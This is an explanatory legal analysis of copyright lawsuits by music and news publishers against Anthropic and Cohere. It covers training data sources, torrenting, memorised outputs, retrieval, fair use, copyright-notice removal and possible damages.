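# What Oppenheim + Zebrak's suits against Anthropic and Cohere imply for training data and model guardrails

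## What are these lawsuits, and where do they stand?

Oppenheim + Zebrak is a law firm in Washington and New York that brings copyright cases for publishers and record companies. Since October 2023 it has filed four suits against developers of large language models. Three are against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, for allegedly copying song lyrics. The fourth is against Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its Command models to businesses, for allegedly copying news and magazine articles. By early December 2026, no court had decided whether either company infringed these plaintiffs' copyrights.

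Oppenheim + Zebrak's clients include Sony Music Entertainment, Warner Music Group, HarperCollins and Penguin Random House, according to Legal 500's *North America* guide to law firms. Much of the firm's earlier work concerned piracy. Its *O+Z press releases* list suits against the pirate book site Library Genesis and against Google for advertising pirated textbooks. The firm also represented the publishing industry in the $1.5 billion settlement of Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action over pirated books.

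### The suits and their claims

The lyrics litigation began in October 2023, when publishers from the Universal, Concord and ABKCO groups sued Anthropic over about 500 songs (Concord I). In January 2026 publishers from the same groups filed a much larger suit, Concord II, which also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Benjamin Mann. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued the same three defendants on 28 August 2026. Anthropic rejects the allegations, and a spokesperson accused the lawyers of "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts". Hong counts five music-copyright suits against the company, including those BMG and Round Hill Music filed through other lawyers (*Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*, 2026).

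Most of the claims allege direct infringement, meaning that the defendant itself made or distributed the copies. Secondary liability is responsibility for copying by someone else, such as a user. Judge Eumi Lee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who hears Concord I and Concord II, describes its two forms in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). Contributory infringement means knowingly helping or inducing the copying, and vicarious infringement means profiting from copying that one has the power to stop. The music publishers also sue over copyright management information (CMI), the title, author, owner and licence terms attached to a work. Federal law forbids intentionally removing CMI with reason to know that doing so will enable or conceal infringement.

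| Suit | Parties | Court and filing date | Works at issue | Claims | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concord I | Eight music publishers v. Anthropic | Tennessee, October 2023; now Northern District of California | Lyrics of 499 songs | Direct infringement; CMI removal | Both sides have asked for a ruling without trial; none yet |
| Concord II | Publishers from the same groups v. Anthropic, Amodei and Mann | Northern District of California, 28 January 2026 | 714 works for torrenting; 20,517 for training and outputs | Direct infringement; contributory infringement (founders only); CMI removal | Judge dismissed claims in November and let the publishers rewrite them |
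| Sony and Warner suit | Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music v. Anthropic, Amodei and Mann | Northern District of California, 28 August 2026 | Hundreds or more for torrenting; tens of thousands for training and outputs | Infringement; CMI removal | Complaint filed |
| The Cohere case | 14 news and magazine publishers v. Cohere | Southern District of New York, 13 February 2025 | About 4,000 works | Direct and secondary infringement; trademark claims | Requests for a ruling without trial due 18 December |

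### Four points at which a system may copy a text

An AI company can copy the same song or article several times, at different points and for different reasons, so a defence that works for one copy may not work for another.

An AI company first copies text onto its servers by crawling web pages, downloading ready-made collections, or buying and scanning books. In their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music allege that Anthropic scraped the licensed lyric sites Musixmatch and LyricFind, downloaded the datasets Common Crawl, The Pile and Books3, and scanned millions of second-hand books. They also allege that it used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to take at least seven million pirated books from Library Genesis and a similar site, Pirate Library Mirror. BitTorrent uploads a file to other users while downloading it, so the publishers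 treat each download as violating both the right to reproduce a work and the right to distribute it.

Concord II makes the same accusation about torrenting. Its torrenting count covers 714 works, according to *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026) on PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright filings. At first, the publishers also brought a contributory claim against Anthropic. They redirected it at Amodei and Mann after the Supreme Court held in Cox v. Sony that contributory infringement requires intent and not just knowledge, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026). Concord I contains no torrenting claim because a judge refused to let the publishers add one in October 2025, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026).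 The source of the lyrics still matters in Concord I, but as part of the dispute over training. In the Cohere case, the news publishers object to crawlers that copied articles from their websites. They say they had used robots.txt, a file that gives crawlers instructions, to tell Cohere's bots to stay away.

To train a model, engineers strip menus and footers from the pages, cut the text into short units and run it through the model, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next unit better. This makes further copies, and all four suits claim infringement at this stage. It seems hard for Anthropic to contest that it trained on the publishers' lyrics, since their motion, described in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026), cites an admission that the training data for at least one Claude model contained lyrics to at least 100 of their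 works. The CMI claims in the three lyrics suits also start with training. The Concord I publishers allege that Anthropic chose a text-extraction tool called Newspaper over another, jusText, because Newspaper removed copyright notices more thoroughly. They extend the claim to Claude's answers, which they say give lyrics without naming their owners.

The third point is memorised output, where a prompt leads a trained model to reproduce some of its training text word for word. The Concord I publishers say that Claude produced their lyrics for users who wanted a translation, guitar chords, homework help or even a new song, and they are suing Anthropic for direct infringement. Anthropic replies that whoever types the prompt is the direct infringer, and that many of the prompts came from the publishers' own agents (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*,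 2026). If the user is the direct infringer, Anthropic could only be secondarily liable, and the publishers moved to drop their secondary claims in Concord I in April 2026. Much therefore depends on whether the user or Anthropic "makes" the copy. Concord II and the Sony and Warner suit also include output claims.

Only the Cohere case centres on retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents when a user asks a question and gives the ones that look relevant to the model to answer from. An article can therefore reach the user verbatim even if it was never in the training data or has been deleted from it. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), the publishers allege that with RAG on, Cohere's Command returns whole articles, long excerpts or "substitutive summaries", meaning summaries so close and full that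 they replace the article. They claim that Cohere infringes directly, both by fetching the articles and by delivering them, and that it is secondarily liable for what its users do. They also allege that with RAG off, Command often invents an article when a user asks for a real one, and puts the publisher's name on it. The trademark claims concern these invented articles, since they copy no text.

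### The four fair-use factors

The fair use defence could excuse copying at any of these points. The US Copyright Act gives judges four factors to weigh together, and the defendant has to prove that the use was fair. Two texts from the suits, the lyric of "White Christmas" and a New Yorker article about undecided voters, help to show how the factors work. The publishers say Claude went on reproducing the lyric after they sued. *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Command allegedly copied eight of the article's ten paragraphs with very minor changes.

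The first factor in the statute is the purpose and character of the use. Commercial copying counts against the copier, while transformative use, which has a different purpose or character from the original's, counts in the copier's favour. A company that trains a model on "White Christmas" so that it can write other kinds of text can fairly claim a different purpose. A company that shows the lyric to someone who wants to sing it is doing what a lyric website does. Much the same distinction applies to learning from the New Yorker article's prose and supplying that prose to a reader.

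Judges also look at the nature of the work, because creative writing gets stronger protection than factual writing. A lyric is almost all expression, while an article also contains facts, which nobody owns. In the Cohere case, Judge Colleen McMahon has said that the company may republish the facts underlying the publishers' reports. A magazine essay on how voters make up their minds is probably more creative, in this sense, than a bare report of election results.

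The share of the work taken also matters, as does whether it includes the most important part. Training generally uses the entire song or article. Outputs vary far more, from just the headline of the New Yorker piece to eight paragraphs, which are most of it. It is harder to quote only a small share of a song, since a few lines can be a quarter of it.

Outputs can also harm the market for the original. Someone who gets "White Christmas" from Claude doesn't need Musixmatch or LyricFind, which pay for the right to display lyrics, and someone who gets most of the article has little reason to visit the magazine. This harm is easy to see when an output copies the text. It is harder to judge whether the law should count the fees a developer might have paid for a training licence, or "market dilution", the harm from large numbers of AI-written songs that compete with human ones but copy none of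 them. The two sides in Concord I disagree about both, and about how far the 2025 rulings on books in Bartz and Kadrey v. Meta, which favoured the developers on training, apply to lyrics.

### What the rulings so far have decided

Headlines about "wins" in these suits can mislead, because most of the rulings so far answered narrower questions than whether anyone infringed.

A motion to dismiss comes before anyone has proved anything, so the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would add up to a plausible claim. Judge Lee dismissed the secondary and CMI claims in Concord I in March 2025 but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. In October 2025 she let the amended claims proceed. Anthropic objected that some of the new allegations were "not true", but she replied that she had to accept them for the moment and that Anthropic could present its version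 of the facts later. Neither her October order nor Judge McMahon's refusal in November 2025 to dismiss the disputed claims against Cohere is a finding about what either company did or knew.

The same caution applies when a defendant wins. On 4 November 2026, Judge Lee dismissed claims in Concord II with leave to amend (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*), but the defendants had challenged only part of the suit. According to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026), Anthropic's motion did not challenge the torrenting count against the company, and Amodei's did not challenge the contributory claim against him.

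The Concord I publishers sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restrains a party while the case is pending, to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics. Judge Lee refused in March 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the proposed order was too broad and too vague. It could have covered several hundred thousand songs, including songs the publishers had yet to acquire, and Anthropic could not have told which ones to leave out. The publishers had also failed to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair later. She did not consider whether the training infringed. Claude's outputs were no longer in dispute at that stage because Anthropic had agreed to keep its guardrails, the measures meant to stop a model from reproducing protected text.

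Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, available when the important facts are not in dispute, and it can settle infringement or fair use outright. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins California Transfer for Lyrics Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reports that a Tennessee judge sent Concord I to California in June 2024 after the publishers failed to show that the court had jurisdiction over Anthropic. On 23 March 2026 the publishers asked for partial summary judgment, with a list of 218 facts that they called undisputed. Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April. Judge Lee heard argument on 21 and 30 October and had not ruled by early December. If she finds that important facts are still in dispute, those questions go to trial.

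Judge Lee will not simply hold Concord II until that answer comes. Her *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) paused the related lyrics cases for about 90 days but refused Anthropic's request to freeze Concord II indefinitely, because that case raises claims that Concord I does not. She also asked the parties whether they could litigate a representative sample of works first, which seems sensible with more than 20,000 on the list.

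The Cohere case is proceeding separately in New York. Under Judge McMahon's revised schedule, posted by the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, summary judgment motions and the parties' joint trial plan are due on 18 December 2026. Even if that date holds, a decision on the merits is unlikely before 2027.

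## Is training on lyrics and news fair use, and does a licensing market change the answer?

The first US appeals court ruling on AI training, in September 2026, concerned a legal search tool that wrote no text of its own. The closest precedents for Claude and Command are two June 2025 decisions on books. Both favoured the developer, and both judges refused to count the fees a developer might have paid for a training licence. They disagreed sharply on whether competition from AI-written works can make training unfair, a question that matters a great deal for songs. Both sit on the same court as Judge Lee, but neither decision binds her.

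### Two rulings on books

Three authors brought *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites or had bought and scanned. For the purposes of his ruling, Judge William Alsup accepted the authors' claim that the trained models had memorised their books almost verbatim, but he still called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. He held that this did not excuse the pirated library. Filters screened the models' output before it reached the public, and the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy.

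Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a suit by thirteen authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. Even so, he wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. He agreed that training is transformative but thought harm to the market for the originals mattered more than the purpose of the copying.

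The authors lost because of weaknesses in their arguments and evidence. They said Llama could reproduce snippets of their books, but the snippets were too short to matter. They also said Meta had cost them licence fees, but Judge Chhabria refused to count those. He thought they might have won by arguing market dilution, the idea that Llama would help flood the market with similar books, but they said very little about it and offered no evidence. He stressed that his ruling covered only these thirteen authors and did not mean that Meta's training was lawful.

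Judge Alsup had dismissed the dilution argument, writing that teaching schoolchildren to write well could also lead to "an explosion of competing works" and that copyright law does not protect authors from that. Judge Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because, unlike a schoolchild, a person with a language model can produce countless books with almost no time or effort. In his view, copyright exists to give people a reason to create, and large numbers of cheap substitutes take that reason away whether or not any of them copies a sentence. He expected that Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but that lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose some of theirs.

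Judge Chhabria did not need this theory to decide the case, since Meta won anyway, so other judges may consider it but are not bound by it. It is still an unusually detailed guide to the evidence a later plaintiff should collect, and the music publishers have followed it.

### The appeals court ruling in Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026) is a better precedent for rights holders. The Third Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, no US appeals court had previously addressed whether AI training can be fair use.

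Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short statements of the points of law in a judgment. Ross, a start-up, wanted to build a rival that answered questions in plain language. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos that paired questions with passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. Ross trained its search engine on these memos. The engine answered users with passages from the opinions, which are in the public domain.

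The trial judge found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes, and on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld that decision. The appeals court held that Ross had meant to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

This helps the publishers because it shows that training can be unfair even when the outputs don't infringe. Ross's users saw only passages from court opinions. It helps them less against Claude, because Ross advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices and some law firms switched, whereas Claude is a general-purpose product that few people subscribe to in place of a lyrics website. Judge Montgomery-Reeves herself called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

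Commentators read the ruling according to their sympathies. Madigan's 2026 post for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, is titled *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The decision does not bind judges in California or New York, and the Third Circuit is not hostile to fair use in general. In April 2026, in ASTM v. UpCodes, it held that a website's word-for-word republication of technical standards that had become part of building codes was probably fair use. The law firm Sterne Kessler attributes that result to the standards body's failure to prove that the website had taken its customers.

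### What were the lyrics for?

The music publishers want Judge Lee to ask what Anthropic did with lyrics in particular, rather than what it does with text in general. For this, Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith, about a Warhol portrait of the singer Prince based on a photograph. The justices looked at the particular use in dispute, a magazine illustration, and found that it had much the same purpose as the photograph. The publishers also say nothing in the evidence shows that lyrics help Claude write code or interpret a medical scan.

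The publishers argue that training on lyrics helped Claude supply them. They say Anthropic's internal records show that the company trained Claude to answer requests for lyrics, and that Claude gave their investigators exact or nearly exact copies of all 499 songs in the suit. This is their main argument that the case differs from the book cases. They quote Judge Alsup's remark that if Claude had given the public infringing copies, "this would be a different case".

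Anthropic replied in April 2026 that it had collected the lyrics as part of web text, along with billions of other copyrighted works, and had no particular need for them. Under Warhol, a commercial copier needs some other justification when its purpose is close to the original's. The publishers argued in August that Anthropic had no such justification if it did not need the lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

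In September Anthropic answered that a general-purpose model requires essentially all the text on the public web, and that lyrics make up very little of a collection running to hundreds of billions of words. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) sets out two of Anthropic's other arguments. The company says it had little reason to build a model to supply lyrics, because they are free to read online. It also says the publishers have treated training and outputs as one use, when *Warhol* requires a court to examine each use separately.

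The publishers' argument about need probably proves too much, because every owner could make it. A developer needs text in bulk, but it could drop almost any single work from a collection this large without noticing. The argument is stronger for lyrics than for most writing, because many lyrics sit on a few well-known licensed websites that a developer could leave out. If the publishers can prove that Anthropic sought out those sites, Anthropic will find it much harder to argue that it collected the lyrics incidentally.

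Judge Lee's remarks at the two October hearings gave each side reason to worry. On 21 October she seemed open to Anthropic's defence, saying that "mash-up" lyrics from an AI might be fair use and wondering how to "slice and dice" the case (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). The publishers call these mash-ups unlicensed remixes. On 30 October she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Judges often test arguments aloud and then decide the other way, but her questions suggest that she may treat exact copies, mash-ups and new lyrics differently, which neither side has asked her to do.

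### Does market dilution count?

The publishers say that the lyrics Claude writes harm them even when those lyrics copy nothing. An advertiser that needs words for a jingle can ask Claude instead of hiring a songwriter. Streaming makes the problem worse, because services such as Spotify divide a fixed pool of money according to each song's share of the streams. If a $100 pool is divided among 100 streams of human-written songs, each stream earns $1. If AI-written songs add 25 streams, each stream earns 80 cents, and the human songwriters together lose $20.

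The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, supports the theory. In a 2025 report that the publishers quote, it warned that the speed and scale of AI output "pose a serious risk of diluting markets" for works like those in the training data.

Some of the best evidence against the publishers comes from Universal Music Group, the parent of several plaintiffs. In March 2026 it told investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue", according to PayAuthors. Anthropic also cites an expert who found that Claude had not reduced interest in online lyrics. The publishers respond that they need only show that harm would be likely if everyone did what Anthropic did, and they point to AI songs crowding streaming platforms and charts. That is a fair reading of the law, and Universal's statement about its royalties in early 2026 does not rule out later harm. But Judge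 Chhabria wanted evidence of how Meta's own models were affecting the authors' own market. By that standard, the publishers would have to connect songs on Spotify to Claude, which writes words and does not make recordings.

Even good evidence may not be enough if the theory is legally wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) for Anthropic makes the best case that it is. Copyright protects a writer's expression but not ideas, styles or themes. The brief therefore argues that a new love song in the style of an old one takes nothing the first songwriter owns, and that any sales the first songwriter loses are ordinary competition. It cites a 2015 ruling on Google Books, which showed short extracts from scanned books. The judges held that if a reader found a fact in an extract and so didn't buy the book, the lost sale did not count, because nobody owns the fact.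 Judge Chhabria would presumably answer that the developer did copy expression during training, and that the flood of competing works results from that copying.

The US Justice Department has since sided with the developers. On 1 September 2026 it filed a statement in the New York litigation against OpenAI, arguing that training is fair use and that dilution is a "deeply flawed" theory (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). The statement does not bind judges. The law professor Matthew Sag mostly agrees with the department and notes, in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, that it separates training from any infringing outputs that follow, much as Anthropic does. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the filing took key agencies by surprise.

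### Do lost licence fees count?

Suppose a publisher offers to let AI companies train on a song for $1,000, and a developer trains on it without paying. The publisher has lost $1,000 only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. If the unpaid fee automatically counted as market harm under the fourth fair-use factor, no defence could succeed on that factor, because even a critic who quoted two lines in a review would have cost the publisher a fee.

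The Supreme Court warned of this "danger of circularity" in Google v. Oracle in 2021, and both book judges avoided it by finding that the authors had no right to the market for training licences. Judge Alsup wrote that this market "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", and Judge Chhabria agreed.

The publishers reply that their licensing market already exists. They say copyright owners have signed hundreds of agreements with AI developers, and that the publishers have licensed songs for training to two AI music companies, Udio and Klay Vision. They cite VHT v. Zillow, a 2019 case about property photographs, in which the appeals court for California accepted a handful of licences as evidence of a real market. The Recording Industry Association of America, the record companies' trade body, supports them. Its best point, to judge from EFF's rebuttal, is that owners traditionally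 license this kind of use and that licences give both sides legal certainty. EFF answers that companies sign partly to avoid being sued, so the deals don't prove that the law requires licences.

That seems right but incomplete, because existing deals show that a market could work. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, a 1994 case about photocopied journal articles, the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees because publishers had a workable way to collect them. Its decisions bind Judge McMahon in the Cohere case, but not Judge Lee. The Copyright Office similarly argued in its 2025 report that unlicensed training should count against the developer where licences are available, but not where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable.

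Licensing lyrics looks much easier than licensing books. Judge Chhabria found that Meta considered spending up to $100 million on book licences, but discovered that individual authors usually held the rights and that no organisation could license them together. Music publishers control millions of songs and already license them in bulk. EFF warns that nobody could license all of Common Crawl, which holds more than 9.5 petabytes of data. This is convincing for the web as a whole, but much less so for a few large lyric catalogues.

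The deals also cover different things:

- **Display of lyrics.** The publishers license LyricFind, Musixmatch, Genius, Spotify and Apple Music to show lyrics to the public, and LyricFind and Musixmatch sublicense them to companies such as Google.
- **Training on songs.** The agreements with Udio and Klay Vision cover training, at prices that are not public.
- **Training and display of news.** Amazon's 2025 agreement with the New York Times lets it train models on articles and show summaries and short excerpts. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $20 million to $25 million a year.
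- **Display of magazine articles.** Condé Nast, the New Yorker's owner and one of the publishers suing Cohere, agreed in 2024 to let OpenAI show its articles in ChatGPT, for an undisclosed sum.

Training fees raise the circularity problem, but display fees don't when a model reproduces a whole lyric, because the right to show a lyric in full plainly belongs to its owner. A developer therefore needs to check a licence's scope as carefully as its price, since permission to display a lyric may not include permission to train on it, or vice versa.

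Proof is another difficulty. When Judge Lee refused the injunction in March 2025, the publishers had no evidence that Anthropic's training had reduced the fees their licensees paid. She also declined to define a market for training licences while the fair use question was still open. This is the circularity problem again, but she can still count lost fees now.

A developer could win the argument about lost fees and still have to pay for a licence. Judge Chhabria thought that if training failed the fair-use test for another reason, such as dilution, the usual result would be a licence rather than a ban. He called the idea that such rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous", because companies expecting to make billions could afford to pay. The Justice Department disagrees. It told the judge in the OpenAI litigation that "paid licensing" would put American companies at a disadvantage (Albanese,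 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

### Why news may come out differently

The second fair use factor, the nature of the work, favors the music publishers more than the news publishers, because the federal appeals court that covers California has placed lyrics at the core of copyright protection. A developer that trained on news reports can argue that it wanted the facts, but that argument is less convincing for the reviews and long features that some of the publishers suing Cohere sell.

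The fourth factor is less predictable. Judge Chhabria used magazine articles as one of his examples of dilution, and found it easy to imagine their market shrinking if a model produced similar articles for free. That is plausible for a guide to buying a mattress but less so for breaking news, because a model trained on last year's articles cannot report this morning's vote unless it retrieves someone's article about it. Its output then competes with that article on the day the article is worth most.

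Bartz and Kadrey concerned training, so they give Cohere little help with retrieval. Cohere's better argument comes from the Google Books case. If readers skip an article because they got its facts from Command, the publisher has lost visits but perhaps nothing that copyright protects. The news publishers therefore have to show that they lost readers because Command copied their wording. Their best evidence will be answers that reproduce most of an article, as Command's allegedly did with a New Yorker article.

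## What should a developer know and record about where its data came from?

A developer that trains a model on two copies of the same novel can be liable for only one of them, depending on how it got each copy. In Bartz, Judge Alsup excused the training, whether Anthropic had bought the books or pirated them. He also allowed the company to scan the books it had bought, because each scan replaced a paper copy. But he treated the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification, and he found none. The text of the two copies may be identical, so only a record of how the developer got each file can show which one it had a right to keep.

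### The pirated library and the settlement

Judge Alsup objected both to the source of Anthropic's files and to what the company built with them. Anthropic kept the pirated books in a permanent, general-purpose library, whether or not it went on to train on them. He ruled that it "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library", according to the law firm BakerHostetler's summary of the case. In his view, buying a copy later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reports that the claims over pirated copies were to proceed toward trial.

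Anthropic settled instead, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or a little over $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. It also agreed to destroy the files it had taken from the two pirate libraries, except those it had to preserve as evidence, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. The deal covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. The court gave preliminary approval in September 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Anthropic's bid to dismiss music labels' AI copyright suit* (2025), and BakerHostetler lists a hearing on the settlement's fairness for 23 April 2026. Some authors opted out and are still suing. Anthropic argues that a three-year time limit bars their amended claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

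Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Judge Alsup's ruling on the library. In Kadrey, Judge Chhabria had taken a different approach. He assessed Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, training, and excused them because he excused the training. The authors asked to appeal that part of the ruling early, but he refused in July 2026. Copyhype (2026) points out that, for now, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, will not decide whether a later fair use can excuse copying from a pirate site.

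A developer that downloads from such a site is therefore betting that other judges will prefer Judge Chhabria's approach. Even that approach may not cover BitTorrent, which also uploads the files to strangers, because uploading is much harder to describe as a step in training a model.

### How a case about books led to one about songs

Pirate book libraries contain songbooks. Music publishers license their songs to companies such as Hal Leonard, which print lyrics and sheet music. The Concord II complaint lists 714 songs, including "Sweet Caroline" and "Wild Horses", that the publishers say were in books Anthropic torrented. An engineer who thought of the download as a collection of books might not have known it contained songs.

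The publishers say they learned about the torrenting only in July 2025, from the Bartz rulings, and they accuse Anthropic of concealing it in Concord I. In August they asked Judge Lee to let them add a claim about it to that case. Anthropic replied that this would "fundamentally transform" the suit. Judge Lee refused on 8 October, telling the publishers at the hearing, "I don't see any diligence in terms of exploring this theory" (Miller, 2025).

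Nine months earlier, Judge Chhabria had allowed a similar request from the authors suing Meta. PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026) explains that he found no undue delay, partly because an earlier reference in the case had indicated that Meta was not torrenting. So what a developer tells the other side about its sources can affect whether a later claim comes too late.

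After Anthropic's victory, the publishers put the torrenting claim into a new suit, Concord II, in January 2026. They allege that Benjamin Mann personally took part in the torrenting and that Dario Amodei discussed and authorised it.

Judge Lee's dismissal of claims in November 2026 did not end this second suit. Anthropic had asked her to dismiss only the claims about Claude's outputs and CMI. It argued that the complaint "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). Amodei had challenged only the claim that he directly infringed by torrenting. His lawyers said the publishers had not alleged that he copied anything himself. The publishers replied that a chief executive who directs the copying is directly liable for it, according to PayAuthors.

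Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss the output claim permanently, but she gave the publishers permission to amend it. Anthropic did not ask her to dismiss the torrenting and training claims at this stage, which are the claims most closely tied to how it acquired its data.

### What the claims could cost

A copyright owner who wins can ask for statutory damages instead of proving a loss. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, sets an amount for each work. The usual range is $750 to $30,000. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning that the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. A song counts once in a suit, however many times the defendant copied it.

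| Works | At the $750 minimum | At $3,000, roughly the Bartz payment | At the $150,000 maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499 in Concord I | $374,250 | $1.5 million | $74.9 million |
| 714 in Concord II (torrenting) | $535,500 | $2.1 million | $107.1 million |
| 20,517 in Concord II (training and outputs) | $15.4 million | $61.6 million | $3.08 billion |

The $3 billion in headlines about Concord II comes from the bottom-right cell of this table. To win that much, the publishers would have to prove that Anthropic wilfully infringed every work and persuade the jury to award the maximum for each one. The same calculation for Bartz gives about $72 billion, and Anthropic settled that case for roughly 2% of that amount.

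The maximum statutory damages are 200 times the minimum, so the defendant's state of mind can matter more than the number of songs. The source of the data strongly affects whether a developer can claim good faith. A developer that trained on public web pages can say it honestly believed this was fair use, and two judges have agreed with developers about books. A developer would find it harder to claim an honest mistake if it knew a site was distributing pirated books, as the publishers allege of Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

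### How copyright notices disappear

A developer with a lawful copy of a page can still face a claim over what it removed from that page. Suppose a lyric website shows the words of "White Christmas" with Irving Berlin's name above them and a copyright notice below. A crawler saves the whole page, including the menus and advertisements. An extraction tool designed to keep only the main text then discards the notice as clutter because it is a short line at the foot of the page. The model trains on the lyric without the notice, and if it later reproduces the lyric, it will probably leave out the notice too.

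Removing the notice is unlawful only if Anthropic did it on purpose and had reason to know that this would help cause or hide an infringement. A related rule covers a company that distributes copies knowing that someone has removed the CMI, if it also had reason to know that this would aid or hide an infringement.

Judge Lee dismissed the claim in March 2025 because the publishers had given too few specific facts about Anthropic's intent, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). The publishers came back with more detail, describing a test of the extraction tools jusText and Newspaper on a web page that had footnotes, an owner's name and a "© 2019" notice. jusText left all of these in place, while Newspaper removed them, which Anthropic's founders allegedly considered "a significant improvement". The publishers added that some of the founders knew that language models memorise and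 repeat a lot of their training data.

In October 2025, Judge Lee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that sufficient. She reasoned that if the founders knew Claude might repeat lyrics, they had grounds to know that removing the owners' names would conceal the copying. Anthropic objected that the choice of tool showed only that it wanted to remove the notices, not why.

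This objection may be more persuasive at trial. Engineers have an ordinary reason to remove text that recurs on millions of pages, and the publishers' claim that Anthropic regarded CMI as "useless junk" is at least as consistent with cleaning data as with concealment. But the publishers do not have to prove that Anthropic meant to hide anything, because reasonable grounds to know are enough.

A claim over removing copyright management information (CMI) requires an infringement that the removal helps or hides. In June 2025 Judge Chhabria rejected the authors' CMI claim against Meta because he had found the training to be fair use, so there was no infringement to conceal. If Judge Lee rules that training on lyrics is fair use, much of the CMI claim about training will probably fail too.

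A Ninth Circuit ruling has made these claims harder still. In Doe v. GitHub, programmers said that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, reproduced their code without its licence notices. The trial judge dismissed their CMI claims because Copilot's output was not identical to their code. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Lee, upheld the dismissal. Anthropic told her about the ruling the next day, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). It has also cited the ruling against the music publisher BMG's CMI claim, which has a hearing on 24 February 2027 (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026)).

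A rule that requires identical copies would hurt the music publishers less than it hurt the programmers, because the publishers say Claude reproduced whole lyrics exactly or nearly so. Anthropic also argues that the law protects CMI only on a complete work, which for a song means both the music and the words, and that the publishers never allege that Anthropic had the complete compositions. That argument may work for lyrics copied from a website, but it fits poorly with the torrenting claim, which concerns books that allegedly included sheet music.

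The CMI claims now look like the weakest part of the lyrics suits, but they could still be expensive. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so one violation for each of the 20,517 works could total up to $513 million. A developer can reduce the risk by saving the author, owner and licence details in a separate record before stripping them from the training text. This would make an accusation of concealment harder to believe, though it would not defeat every claim and no court has ordered it.

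### Do records protect a developer or expose it?

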